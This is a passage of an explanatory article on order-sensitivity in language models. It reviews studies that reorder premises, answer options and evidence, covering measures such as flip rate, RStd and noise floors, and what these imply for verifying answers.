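# Order-sensitivity in language model reasoning and what it means for verification

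## What order-sensitivity is and when order should not matter

A language model is order-sensitive when reordering its input changes its output, even though the correct answer stays the same. Researchers have found this when they shuffle the premises of a logic problem, the options of a multiple-choice question, or the documents a model consults before it answers. Order-sensitivity matters for verification, which means establishing that an answer or the model that produced it deserves trust, because the person checking an answer has usually seen only what the model produced for one ordering of the input.

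*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) opens with the premises "If A then B", "If B then C" and "A". C follows from them in all six possible orders. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* defines a sentence as a logical consequence of a set of sentences when logic alone makes it impossible for every sentence in the set to be true and the consequence false. The members of a set have no order, so the order of the premises does not affect what follows from them.

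Logicians treat the irrelevance of premise order as a rule that a system may or may not adopt. Under this rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Substructural Logics* calls commutativity, whatever follows from X together with Y also follows from Y together with X. Ordinary deduction keeps the rule. The Lambek calculus, which Joachim Lambek devised to model grammar, drops it because its premises are strings of words, and "dog bites man" does not mean the same thing as "man bites dog".

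A language model, however, never receives a set of premises. It receives a sequence.

### From a sequence to an answer

A prompt is the text that a person or program submits to a model. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates the numbers for one token using the numbers for others.

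In most language models attention is causal, meaning that a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. When a prompt gives "If A then B" before "If B then C", the model computes its representation of the first rule without any information from the second. Swapping the rules reverses this, so the representation of "If A then B" can now include information from "If B then C", but not the other way around. The last token of the prompt can draw on both rules in either order, but the representations it draws on differ.

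Attention also needs information about how far back each earlier token is. Designers provide this with a position encoding, which represents each token's position numerically. Rotary encoding, a common kind, rotates a token's vectors by an angle that grows with its position. Moving a premise therefore changes the position encoding of its tokens.

*Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions* (Cheng, Zhang and Qiu, 2026) traces both effects in three small open-weight models that handle images as well as text. The researchers gave each model four-option questions in all 24 orders and measured the probability of each option at successive points in the network. In all three models, order made no difference at the input to the first layer but did at the output of the first attention step. The researchers then assigned positions and left-to-right visibility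 by the content of the options instead of their place in the prompt. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with the same answer in all 24 orders from 49% to 96%. Changing only the positions or only the visibility lowered that share to 20% and 27% respectively, so the two seem to act together. Average accuracy fell from 39% to 32%, which is unsurprising because the model was not trained on this arrangement. The experiment requires access to a model's internals, so it cannot show whether the same two causes matter as much in leading companies' closed models. The researchers also found that rounding has a smaller effect, because computers round when they add and can get slightly different totals from the same numbers in a different order.

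The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output y, given a prompt x, is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Every factor depends on x in the order given. According to *Towards Order Fairness* (2026), the problem arises because the parts of many prompts have no intended order, yet the model gives the correct answer a different probability for each ordering.

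Sampling means picking the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely one, which in principle removes chance. However, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) point out in *Same Evidence, Different Answer* that a commercial service may return different answers to an identical prompt even at temperature 0. The Anthropic and OpenAI reasoning models in their study did not accept the setting at all.

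Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a small early difference can affect a long stretch of reasoning and the answer. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 puzzles that listed who stands in front of whom in a line and asked about the two people at the ends. At high effort, the model wrote an average of 2,052 reasoning tokens. On a reshuffled and partly reworded version of the same puzzles, with the same answers, it averaged 3,455.

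### Answer-preserving reorderings

Write x for a prompt, g for a rearrangement of it, and y*(x) for the correct answer to x. Then g is an answer-preserving reordering of x when

y*(g(x)) = y*(x)

Jiang and Zhai impose the same condition on the matched versions of their puzzles. A model is order-sensitive on x if g meets this condition but the model's outputs for x and g(x) differ.

The definition must specify which parts of a prompt can move. Cheng and colleagues divide a prompt into a fixed opening, movable units and a fixed ending. They reorder the units but keep the words within each unit in order, and they keep each image with the text it belongs to. In the deduction above, each premise is a unit and the question "Is C true?" is the ending. Three premises have 6 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so most tests can only try a sample of them.

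A tester can often be sure that two orderings of a problem have the same correct answer without knowing what that answer is. For example, someone who cannot solve a hard logic problem can still see that swapping two of its premises does not change the solution. This makes order-sensitivity easy to test, even on questions nobody has answered yet.

The correct answer in the equation has to be the content of an option, not its label. If a question about Australia's capital offers "A: Sydney, B: Canberra" and a tester swaps the two cities, the correct letter changes from B to A but the correct city stays the same. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore translate each letter back into its option before comparing answers. A flip here is a change in the content of the answer between two orderings of the same item. It can occur even when the correct option keeps its position. Cheng and colleagues show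 LLaVA a clock with a cartoon character on it and list "Mickey Mouse" second in both orderings. Only the three wrong options change places, but the model's answer changes from Mickey Mouse to Bugs Bunny.

A difference in output is harder to define because models sample their answers, so two runs can disagree even when the underlying probabilities are the same. Strictly, order-sensitivity is a difference between the probabilities of answers given x and those given g(x), and one run of each cannot establish it. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o mini about a son who can build a Lego castle from instructions and a daughter who can design a Lego garden, and asked which child is smarter. The model chose the son when "my son" was the first option and the daughter when "my daughter" was. But they asked only once in each order, and a model that picked either child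 with equal probability would also give two different answers half the time. Repeating the identical prompt as well gives a noise floor, the rate at which answers change through sampling alone. This can be compared with the flip rate, the share of items whose answer changes at least once across a stated number of orderings.

The Lego question has no right answer, but the definition probably still covers it because the best reply is the same in either order. That reply is that the description doesn't establish who is smarter.

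### Where order carries meaning

Rearranging many ordinary prompts changes the correct answer. Order independence is therefore too strong a requirement as a general rule, although Guan and colleagues call it a "necessary requirement for reasoning" and ask that a model respond the same way whatever the order of a query's content.

Stories are the most familiar case in which order matters. "Amanda and Beau fell in love and got married" and "Amanda and Beau got married and fell in love" join the same two clauses, and in classical logic "P and Q" is true exactly when "Q and P" is. Yet most readers infer a different sequence of events from each sentence, and a good reader asked whether the love came before the wedding will answer differently for each. The philosopher H. P. Grice explained this by proposing that cooperative speakers follow certain maxims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia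 of Philosophy's *Implicature*, the maxim of Manner includes a call for order. The encyclopedia article *Conversational Implicature*, the source of the Amanda and Beau example, explains that an orderly speaker will therefore generally present events in the order they occurred.

When Chen and colleagues reordered the sentences of school arithmetic problems, they discarded problems in which no other order would keep the answer, such as those that follow a chain of events, and checked by hand that the answers to the rest stayed the same. In one problem they kept, the answer stays the same only because of a single phrase. Thomas withdraws $1,000 in twenty-dollar bills. After getting home, he spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into fives. The reordered text then adds that he lost 10 bills "while getting home". He therefore reached home with 40 bills, kept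 20 of them, and ends with 240 fives. The faulty solution that Chen and colleagues show subtracts the ten bills at the end and arrives at 290. Without the words "while getting home", that answer would be correct, because readers usually assume that events happened in the order in which they are told.

Order also matters when a pronoun refers back to an earlier sentence. "Mary met a student yesterday. He needed help" makes sense, but if the sentences are reversed, "he" has no one to refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Semantics* (2010) describes a theory built for such cases, in which the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to a listener's information. The theory also helps explain when order doesn't matter. Three statements p, q and r, each true or false, give eight possibilities. "Not p" rules out four of them and "q or not r" rules out one more, leaving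 three. The same three remain if the two sentences come in the opposite order. Sentences that only rule out possibilities can therefore go in any order, but a sentence that introduces someone has to come before the sentences that refer back to that person. The premises of the A-B-C deduction only rule out possibilities, which is a better reason to expect invariance there (the same answer under every ordering) than a general principle about reasoning.

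Some prompts refer to their own layout, so reordering them can change their meaning or their correct answer. "All of the above" makes sense as a fourth option but not as the first, and a question about "the second image" has a new correct answer if the images are swapped. Such items are common enough to distort a measurement. When Paruchuri and colleagues screened two collections of questions about several images, they had to exclude 52 of the 70 items from Mantis-Eval and 5 of the 200 from MedFrameQA because the question or its options referred to an image by its position. Without that screen, a tester would count a model's answer changes as order-sensitivity even when the model had read the question correctly. A tester could instead update the reference to match the image's new position, but the test would then change wording as well as order. Jiang and Zhai run separate controls for the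 two, since a model that handles shuffling well may still have difficulty when "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy".

Ranked search results are the least clear case. Paruchuri and colleagues shuffle the ranked documents that a retrieval system gives a model and count a changed answer as a flip. This is fair when the question has one factual answer that doesn't depend on the ranking, but not when the question is which result the search engine rated highest. Questions on which two documents disagree fall in between. A reader who knows that the list is ranked may reasonably give the top document more weight, in which case the correct answer may change when the list is shuffled. People can disagree about y* for these questions, and therefore about whether the model has made a mistake.

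As examples of high stakes, Guan and colleagues mention the order in which a doctor prescribes medications and the steps for assembling a machine. But in both, the order is part of the content, so a model ought to be sensitive to it. The fault to worry about would be a model changing a correct sequence when irrelevant parts of the request are moved.

### Prompt, training text and reasoning

A user or program can change the order of a prompt, but the order of information in the training text can also affect a model. When a training document states a fact in one direction, the model may learn it only in that direction, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. Reordering the prompt cannot fix this, since the prompt may contain only the question.

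The model's own reasoning also has an order, and much of that order is fixed. In the deduction, the premises can come in any order, but the step to B has to come before the step to C, which relies on it. The definition of an answer-preserving reordering therefore applies to what a model reasons from, but only partly to the reasoning it writes. In practice, the order of the prompt also affects the order of the reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that models tend to use rules in the order the prompt lists them, and may invent a fact when the next rule does not yet apply.

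### What there is to verify

Suppose a model receives the three premises and answers that C is true. Someone verifying this answer could be checking any of three things.

One thing to verify is the model's answer. This means asking whether the conclusion C follows from the premises, and whether we can check that without considering what the model would have said if the premises had been in a different order.

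Verification can also target the reasoner. Jiang and Zhai adapt the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between knowing a language and using it. They define performance as what a model does on particular items, and competence as the reliable application of a rule to every problem it governs. They count a model as competent on an item only if it answers correctly under every equivalent presentation, which amounts to robust correctness when the presentations differ only in order. They add that a finite test can reveal a violation within the whole family of problems but cannot certify that there are none. The question is how strongly a model's success on tested orderings supports expecting success on untested ones, and how much a single changed answer weakens that evidence.

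Order-sensitivity also complicates claims about what a model believes. People say that a model thinks a contract is valid or believes a patient has pneumonia, and they may ask for its credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. If the model reverses its verdict when the same evidence is reordered, it is unclear which answer reports its belief. It is also unclear whether the reversal counts against the belief, against the answer as a report of it, or against ascribing a belief to the model at all. When evidence arrives piece by piece, it also matters whether the pieces are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, because only then does the order carry no information.

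## Measuring order-sensitivity in answer options and evidence

Much of the evidence on order-sensitivity comes from multiple-choice questions, because a tester can shuffle the options and mark the answers automatically. Studies in 2023 and 2024 established the basic effect. Pouya Pezeshkpour and Estevam Hruschka found that reordering the options changed models' scores, Chujie Zheng and colleagues traced part of this effect to a preference for particular option letters, and Norah Alzahrani and colleagues found that reordering could change how models rank against one another. The models from that period are long out of date, but the measures are still in use. These measures are easy to confuse, and a model can appear much more sensitive to order on one than on another.

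### Two orderings of the same questions

Suppose a tester asks every question twice, with the options in two different orders. Let R be the share of questions the model gets right both times, D the share it gets wrong both times, and U the share it gets right exactly once. Every question falls into one of these groups, so

R + D + U = 1

Suppose a model answers each question under two orderings. Let R be the share of questions it gets right both times, U the share it gets right only once, and D the share it gets wrong both times. Its mean accuracy is R + U/2. Its robust correctness, meaning the share of questions it gets right under every ordering tried, is R. If each question has only two options, a model that is wrong both times must have given the same wrong answer, so invariance is R + D and the flip rate is U.

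With more than two options, a model can give a different wrong answer in each order, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital in one and Melbourne in the other. That is a flip, although the grade stays the same. R + D then measures only whether the grade is stable. Invariance is R plus the part of D in which the model repeats its wrong answer, and the flip rate is U plus the rest of D.

Here is an invented result for 300 two-option questions:

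| | Right in second order | Wrong in second order |
|---|---|---|
| Right in first order | 150 | 50 |
| Wrong in first order | 50 | 50 |

Accuracy is 200 out of 300, or 67%, in both orders, but the model changed its answer on 100 questions, a flip rate of one third. Comparing accuracy before and after reversing the options would therefore miss the effect of order. R is 1/2, D is 1/6 and U is 1/3, so robust correctness is 50%, well below the 67% accuracy in either order.

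High accuracy does leave less room for flips. In the two-option case U can be at most 2(1 − A), where A is mean accuracy, so a model that averages 90% can flip on up to 20% of questions and its robust correctness lies between 80% and 90%. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give the general version. If each question has K options, the tester tries K orderings and F is the flip rate, then

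F ≤ K(1 − A)

This inequality holds because if a question has one right answer and the model's choice changes between orderings, at least one of its choices must be wrong. The inequality also sets an upper limit on accuracy, which a tester can compute without an answer key. If a model changes its answer on 40% of four-option questions across four orderings, its average accuracy cannot exceed 90%. This limit is usually well above the model's actual accuracy, and there is no matching lower limit, since a model that never changes its answer may be wrong every time.

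Reducing order-sensitivity can also make wrong answers more stable. Ok and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. One remedy they tried presents each question with its options in a given order and in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities the model assigns to each option, and picks the option with the largest product. On benchmarks with at least three options, this removed about a third of the flips. Mean accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer under every ordering rose by 6.2 points. For about nine in ten of these newly stable wrong answers, the model had already chosen that option more often than any other. Since the gain in consistency came partly from wrong answers becoming stable, a fall in the flip rate means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

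### The noise floor

Chance variation between runs raises the flip rate. If a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time and one other answer the remaining 5%, whatever the order, two runs will disagree on 9.5% of questions, and six runs will include at least one disagreement on 26% of them. A tester who ran each of six orderings once would therefore report a 26% flip rate for a model on which order has no effect.

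A tester can correct for this by subtracting the noise floor, which leaves the excess:

excess = flip rate under reordering − flip rate under repetition

Both flip rates should be measured over the same number of runs, because adding runs can only raise a flip rate. Paruchuri and colleagues caution that the excess is an estimate for a whole set of questions and does not show which individual flips are due to chance and which are due to order. It can be negative when noise dominates.

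Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, measured how much the output of Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small open-weight model, still varies at temperature 0, using 3,380 questions from five benchmarks. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the rounding of each calculation can depend on which requests share the batch. A difference in the last digit can change which token the model picks. When Rane restarted the server and repeated the test, 24.56% of the generated texts changed, along with 3.01% of the final answers and 1.38% of the grades. Sending the requests in a different order, with each prompt unchanged, raised these figures to 29.00%, 3.57% and 1.72%. All of them fell to zero when Rane switched to software whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch, which made generation about 4% slower.

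So researchers who run their own models can remove this source of noise, while customers of a commercial service generally have to measure it. One repeat is not enough to do so, and Rane recommends at least three runs. When Rane compared three restarts in pairs, the number of questions whose grade differed ranged from 25 to 62. A test for configuration changes that used the pair with the fewest differences as its noise floor reported a change on a server where nothing had changed.

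### Position bias and RStd

Position bias is a systematic preference for whatever appears in a given position. Ok and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, what type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical, in that order. They then rotated the list, moving the last option to the top each time, until every option had appeared in every position. The model answered A all four times, so its choice changed from heat to electrical to solar to light, and only the first was correct.

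The usual measure of position bias is RStd, which Zheng and colleagues introduced. Recall at a position is the share of questions the model gets right when the correct option is in that position. RStd is the standard deviation of recall across positions, so it is zero when recall is the same at every position. If recall is 70% at A, 60% at B and C, and 50% at D, RStd is about 7 percentage points.

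An RStd from a single ordering can mislead because the recall at each position then comes from different questions. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found this problem with 1,140 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. In 41 of them, the correct option was of the "all of the above" kind, and in 37 of those it was option D. Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini score each option separately, without seeing its position or the other options. Recall was still lower at D (77.4%) than at the other positions (83.5% to 86.6%). Dropping the 41 questions raised recall at D to 82.6%. The model could not see the positions, so the gap came from the questions. Rotating the options solves this problem because every question then contributes to the recall at every position.

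Even with rotation, a model can have a low RStd and unstable answers. For example, a model might always pick the first option on half of a set of two-option questions and the second option on the other half. Swapping the options changes every answer, so the flip rate is 100%, but recall is 50% at both positions, so RStd is zero.

Hanna and Feng gave the MMLU questions to four small models at temperature 0, with the answer options in every rotation. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for only a letter, its flip rate was 54.74% and its RStd was 5.56 points. When they asked it to reason briefly first, RStd fell to 0.81 and accuracy rose from 59.12% to 65.61%, but the flip rate was 53.25%, a statistically indistinguishable change. With reasoning, the model had almost no position bias as measured by RStd, but it still changed its answer on more than half of the questions.

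An identity that Ok and colleagues prove accounts for this. When every option stands equally often in every position,

RStd = F × S

where F is the flip rate and S is the standard deviation, across positions, of accuracy on the flipping questions alone. A question whose answer never changes is either right at every position or wrong at every position. It adds the same amount to recall everywhere and so has no effect on the spread. Dividing Llama's RStd by its flip rate gives an S of about 10 points without reasoning and 1.5 points with it. About as many answers changed, but the changes no longer favoured correct options in particular places.

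Part of the remaining flip rate was probably chance. Hanna and Feng also ran identical prompts four times on 100 of the questions, to match the four rotations. Llama changed its answer on 10 of them without reasoning and on 27 with it. Subtracting these rates from the flip rates leaves roughly 45 percentage points without reasoning and 26 with it. These figures are rough because the sample is small, but they suggest that reasoning reduced the effect of order while adding noise, and that the two changes offset each other in the flip rate. When asked for a letter alone, GPT-4.1 mini gave the same answer in all four runs on all 100 questions, so nearly all of its 20.26% flip rate when the options rotated on the full set looks like a real effect of order.

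RStd also makes remedies with different effects look alike. In tests by Ok and colleagues, multiplying the probabilities from an ordering and its reverse lowered the average RStd from 6.4 to 3.6 points. So did PriDe, a method from Zheng and colleagues that estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides that preference out. But PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged, and 15.4% of model pairs changed places in the rankings between orderings with or without it. The reversal method reduced that share to 10.6%. RStd does not show this difference, which matters to anyone using a benchmark to choose between two models.

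### Hiding the options

A tester might avoid the problem by not showing the options. Hanna and Feng had each model answer the question in its own words, then used a program to find the closest option. The program checked first for identical text, then for one text contained in the other, and finally for similar meaning, by comparing numerical representations of the texts. Neither the written answer nor the matching depended on the order of the options, so the flip rate was zero by construction.

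Accuracy on MMLU fell from 81.84% to 46.67% for GPT-4.1 mini, from 84.47% to 44.74% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 59.12% to 37.37% for Llama. This is probably because a correct answer written without seeing the options may not closely resemble any of them. For GPT-4.1 mini, the program could not match 155 of the 1,140 answers to any option. When Hanna and Feng let the model see the options while writing its answer and kept the same matching program, accuracy recovered to 83.42%, but the flips also returned, at 16.93%.

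Hiding the options gives zero flips only if the step that matches the written answer to an option also ignores order. In another version, the model did the matching. Llama still flipped on 49.38% of questions when the list rotated, even though the written answer stayed word for word the same. This version cut GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU from 20.26% to 12.63% with no clear change in accuracy, but on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it made Llama and Qwen2.5-7B less accurate and less stable.

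Scoring each option separately, as in the test that removed positions, also rules out flips, but it beat the ordinary format in only three of eight combinations of model and benchmark. Models tended to give several options the same score, and on 21.2% of the MMLU questions Llama's grade depended on how the program broke a tie. A model also cannot judge "all of the above" without seeing the other options. The two methods lose accuracy for different reasons, but both keep the model from comparing the options, which is often part of answering the question.

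### Facet-Probe

The broadest audit here is Facet-Probe, which Paruchuri and colleagues ran in May 2026 on 18 models that handle both text and images. It covers 12 datasets and more than 400,000 model calls. For each item, they drew six random orderings and gave every model the same six. They reordered answer options, passages of evidence, ranked documents, sets of images, and mixed sequences of text, tables and pictures.

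No model was invariant. The table gives flip rates for the six commercial models and the average for all 18, in percent.

| Model | Options | Evidence passages | Ranked documents | Images | Mixed material | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 26 | 17 |
| Gemini-Flash 3 | 17 | 20 | 13 | 14 | 26 | 18 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9 | 23 | 26 | 15 | 24 | 19 |
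| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 28 | 33 | 21 | 30 | 26 |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 23 | 40 | 27 | 31 | 36 | 31 |
| All 18 models | 36 | 41 | 26 | 24 | 50 | 35 |

The best model, Gemini-Pro 3.1, has a mean flip rate of 13.4%. This is a share of items under Paruchuri and colleagues' definition, although they describe it as a share of trials. The weakest, an open-weight Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, averages 62%. A model that does well when one kind of material is reordered may not do well with another. ChatGPT 5.5 has the lowest flip rate on options, at 9%, but it flips on 26% of items when ranked documents are reordered, about three times the rate of Gemini-Pro 3.1.

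All six commercial models now have successors. By December 2026, the strongest public models from the same companies were Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the 13.4% figure is for last spring's best model, which is no longer the best available.

Comparisons between the columns need care. The highest average, 50%, is for mixed material, where the answers were often whole paragraphs and another language model judged whether they were equivalent. For the two Gemini models, on a subset with short reference answers, the flip rate based on this judge was 4.8 to 11.1 points higher than the rate based on comparing answers directly with the reference. Items also differ in how many pieces can be reordered. Some financial documents had 17 pieces, while some image questions had only two images and so only two possible orders, which the researchers repeated to reach six calls.

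The same-order controls change the picture more. For Gemini-Pro 3.1 and Gemini-Flash 3 at temperature 0, the researchers ran the original ordering six times and compared the result with six different orderings. These are the results on two medical benchmarks:

| Benchmark and material | Model | Six orderings | Six repeats | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFrameQA, images | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 10% | 3% | 7 points |
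| MedFrameQA, images | Gemini-Flash 3 | 14% | 10% | 4 points |
| MedXpertQA, evidence | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 20% | 11% | 9 points |
| MedXpertQA, evidence | Gemini-Flash 3 | 21% | 15% | 6 points |

Repetition alone produced 30% to 71% as many flips as reordering did. On the answer options of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it produced about 25% to 49% as many. Order had a measurable effect in every case, but chance could account for most of Gemini-Flash 3's raw flip rate on the medical questions. The flip rates in the larger table are not corrected for chance, so they overstate the effect of order by an amount that varies from test to test.

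Raising the temperature to 0.7 or more shrank the excess further. On answer options, it fell from about 5 points to about 2 for both Gemini models. Order still mattered, since the swing in Gemini-Pro 3.1's accuracy between orderings, after a correction for noise, fell only from about 13 points to 10. Random variation had grown large enough to obscure much of the effect in a measure that counts any change.

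The Claude and ChatGPT models had no matching controls, but the researchers ran a weaker check by calling each model three times on each ordering. The three calls disagreed in 6% of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and in 31% for ChatGPT 5.4-mini. Taking the majority answer for each ordering changed no model's flip rate by more than 4 points. This is decent evidence that chance is not the main cause of the flips, although a majority of three removes only some of the noise.

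More capable models flipped less. Across the 18 models, the rank correlation between capability and flip rate was about −0.95, where −1 would mean that the flip rate fell with every step up in capability. Paruchuri and colleagues treat this as a description of their panel, not a general law, because many of the models are related and the capability estimate comes from the same answers as the flip rate. The inequality between accuracy and flips also guarantees some such relationship. However, Ok and colleagues found the same correlation with accuracy in their 41 models, and it persisted where the inequality imposed no limit and where they measured accuracy and flips on separate questions. It is reasonable to expect newer models to flip less on these datasets, but less clear that they would do so on questions hard enough to challenge them.

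Order-sensitivity seems to depend heavily on task difficulty. When Facet-Probe reordered descriptions of software tools and the request made clear which tool was right, neither Gemini model flipped on any of 200 items. On a harder set of tool requests, both flipped on more than half. The effect of extra reasoning also varied with difficulty. Allowing Gemini-Pro 3.1 up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000 cut its flip rate on MedXpertQA from 41% to 28%, but on the easier MMLU-Pro the rate stayed near 11%. Instructing the model to rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering cut flips on MedXpertQA from 30% to 18% but had no effect on a set of visual mathematics problems.

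### How many orderings an audit needs

A flip rate can only rise as a tester tries more orderings, so two flip rates are comparable only if they come from the same number. Khan and Logesh (2026), in *Maya a1*, measured how much a small audit misses. Their subject was Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that scores a list of options in one pass and does not write text. They gave it 951 questions. Those with three or five options appeared in every rotation, and those with twelve appeared in six random orderings. Laya flipped on 25.8% overall. The researchers then asked what share of the unstable questions a smaller number of orderings, picked at random, would have caught:

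| Options | Orderings in full test | Caught by two | Caught by four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 77% | – |
| 5 | 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 12 | 6 | 48% | 82% |

Some of the decline down the table comes from the increasing number of orderings. An unstable question is hardest to catch when all but one of its n orderings give the same answer. Of the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of orderings, n − 1 include the one that differs, so a random pair catches the instability with probability 2/n, or 67% for three orderings, 40% for five and 33% for six. The observed rates are somewhat higher because the answers to many questions split more evenly.

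The 48% is also an overestimate, because a question counted as unstable only if its answer changed within six orderings. When Khan and Logesh tried 24 orderings on the same 270 questions, the flip rate rose from 26.7% to 35.2%. Of the questions that were unstable across 24 orderings, two orderings would catch only about 36%, and six would catch about three quarters. Twelve options can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways, so even 24 orderings leave almost all of them untested, and any claim about the rest has to rely on a statistical bound.

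Laya works differently from a chatbot, so its exact figures may not carry over, but Paruchuri and colleagues report similar results for the Gemini models. On text questions, a disagreement between two calls caught 47% to 80% of the items that flipped within six. They also found that three orderings exposed most of the flips that six did. For questions with up to five options, running every rotation seems a sensible minimum, since it takes at most five orderings and also allows a fair RStd. With more options, six orderings are enough to compare models but will understate how many answers can change. Measuring the noise floor takes the same number of runs again, so an audit with six orderings takes about twelve calls per question.

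A tester who cannot do this for every question can concentrate on the ones where the model is least confident. Laya flipped on 54% of the questions in the lowest third by computed confidence and on 8% in the highest third. In the models that Ok and colleagues tested, flips also clustered where the two leading options had similar probabilities. The confidence a model states in words is a poorer guide. Paruchuri and colleagues gave seven models medical evidence in stages and asked how confident they were. The flip rate was higher than the stated doubt for every model, by 9 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 62 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini.

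## Reordering the premises of a reasoning problem

A model can work out a question without seeing the answer options, but it has to reason from the premises of a deduction, so their order could affect the reasoning itself. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with generated logic problems in which nonsense words stand for properties of someone called Alice. Each problem gives facts such as "Alice is duve", rules such as "If feg and tess, then rabe", and a conclusion to prove. The conclusion always follows from the facts and rules, and they counted an answer as correct only if every step of the model's proof was valid.

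The researchers listed the rules in the order in which a proof uses them, then rearranged them. They measured each rearrangement by Kendall's tau, which compares the rules two at a time. If C pairs stand in the same relative order as in the proof and D pairs stand in the opposite order, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Proof order has τ = 1 and its exact reverse has τ = −1. At τ = 0.5, three quarters of the pairs keep their relative order, and at τ = 0 half do. The table shows results for 200 problems that each need 12 rules, with no irrelevant rules added. The "invented fact" columns give the share of proofs that went wrong by using a fact the problem neither stated nor implied at that point.

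| τ | GPT-4-turbo: correct | GPT-4-turbo: invented fact | PaLM 2-L: correct | PaLM 2-L: invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proof order) | 96.5% | 1.5% | 88.0% | 8.5% |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 11.5% | 74.5% | 14.5% |
| 0 | 82.0% | 10.0% | 65.5% | 21.5% |
| −0.5 | 84.5% | 10.0% | 59.5% | 29.0% |
| −1 (reverse order) | 84.0% | 12.5% | 57.5% | 30.0% |

PaLM 2-L, a Google model, gets steadily worse as the rules move away from proof order, whereas GPT-4-turbo loses 12 to 20 points as soon as the rules leave proof order, and how far they move seems to matter little. With 200 problems per row, the differences among GPT-4-turbo's last four rows are barely larger than chance would produce. Two weaker models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, scored 30.0% and 16.5% in proof order and no more than 2% in any other order.

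### Inventing a fact to use the next rule

The most common error usually arises because models tend to use rules in the order listed. Suppose a prompt lists "If B then C" before "If A then B" and gives A as a fact. The model starts with "If B then C", which it cannot use yet because it has not derived B. It should first derive B from the second rule, then return to the first. Instead, it often writes "B is true" as though the prompt had given it as a fact, and continues.

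Such an error need not change the verdict. With the premises in reverse order, GPT-4-turbo never denied that the conclusion followed, so all of its failures were proofs with an invented fact or rule. Someone who read only the final "true" would not have noticed them. Tests that grade only verdicts therefore miss part of the effect of order, and they are much more common than tests that grade proofs.

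Chen and colleagues tested whether accuracy depends on where the rules stand in the prompt rather than on their order relative to each other. They gave PaLM 2-L ten irrelevant rules and placed the 12 useful ones together at the beginning, middle or end. Position made almost no difference when the useful rules were in proof order, with accuracy at 36.5%, 36.5% and 35.0% respectively. Shuffling the useful rules roughly halved accuracy, to between 16.0% and 19.5%. The irrelevant rules also lowered accuracy a great deal, since the same model had scored 88.0% in proof order without them.

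Listing the rules in proof order, however, hints at which rule to use next, and a random order removes that hint. The measured drop therefore shows how much the models relied on the hint, but not how much their answers would vary between two orders that both lack it.

### Arithmetic problems and the search for a bad order

The same researchers built R-GSM, a set of 220 school arithmetic problems, each written with its sentences in the original order and again with them rearranged. GPT-4-turbo solved 94.1% of the originals and 85.0% of the rearranged versions. PaLM 2-L fell from 86.4% to 79.5%, Gemini 1.0 Pro from 80.5% to 69.1%, and GPT-3.5-turbo from 67.3% to 51.8%.

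The researchers chose the rearrangements behind these drops by search rather than at random. For each problem, a program tried one sentence order after another until a model failed. If that order kept the answer the same, they could base the rewritten problem on it. This search can find a failure even when failures are rare. Most of the problems have five sentences, and the last one stays in place, which leaves 23 other orders. If a model failed on each of these with an independent probability of only 5%, the search would still find a failing order for 69% of problems.

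The R-GSM figures are not a true worst case either, because the check on the answer removed some failing orders and all four models took the same final test. The figures are good evidence that harmful orders exist and are not hard to find, but they are little evidence of how often a person writing a problem in a natural order will produce one.

The net change in accuracy also understates how many individual results changed. GPT-3.5-turbo's score fell by 15.5 points, but the published percentages imply that it failed about 50 problems it had solved before and solved about 18 it had missed. For GPT-4-turbo, nearly all the changes were from right to wrong. In 45% of the problems it solved only in their original order, it ignored the order in which events happened, as in the problem about Thomas's lost bills. In another 15%, it reached a sentence that depended on a quantity the text had not yet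 given.

### Two random orders compared

Jiang and Zhai provide the most useful comparison with these results because they separated the effect of order from that of wording. Their puzzles were about who stands in front of whom in a line of 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 puzzles at each of nine line lengths. In the table, "same answer" is the share of puzzles on which the model answered the original and changed prompts the same way. Since the answers are yes or no, this share is the invariance defined earlier.

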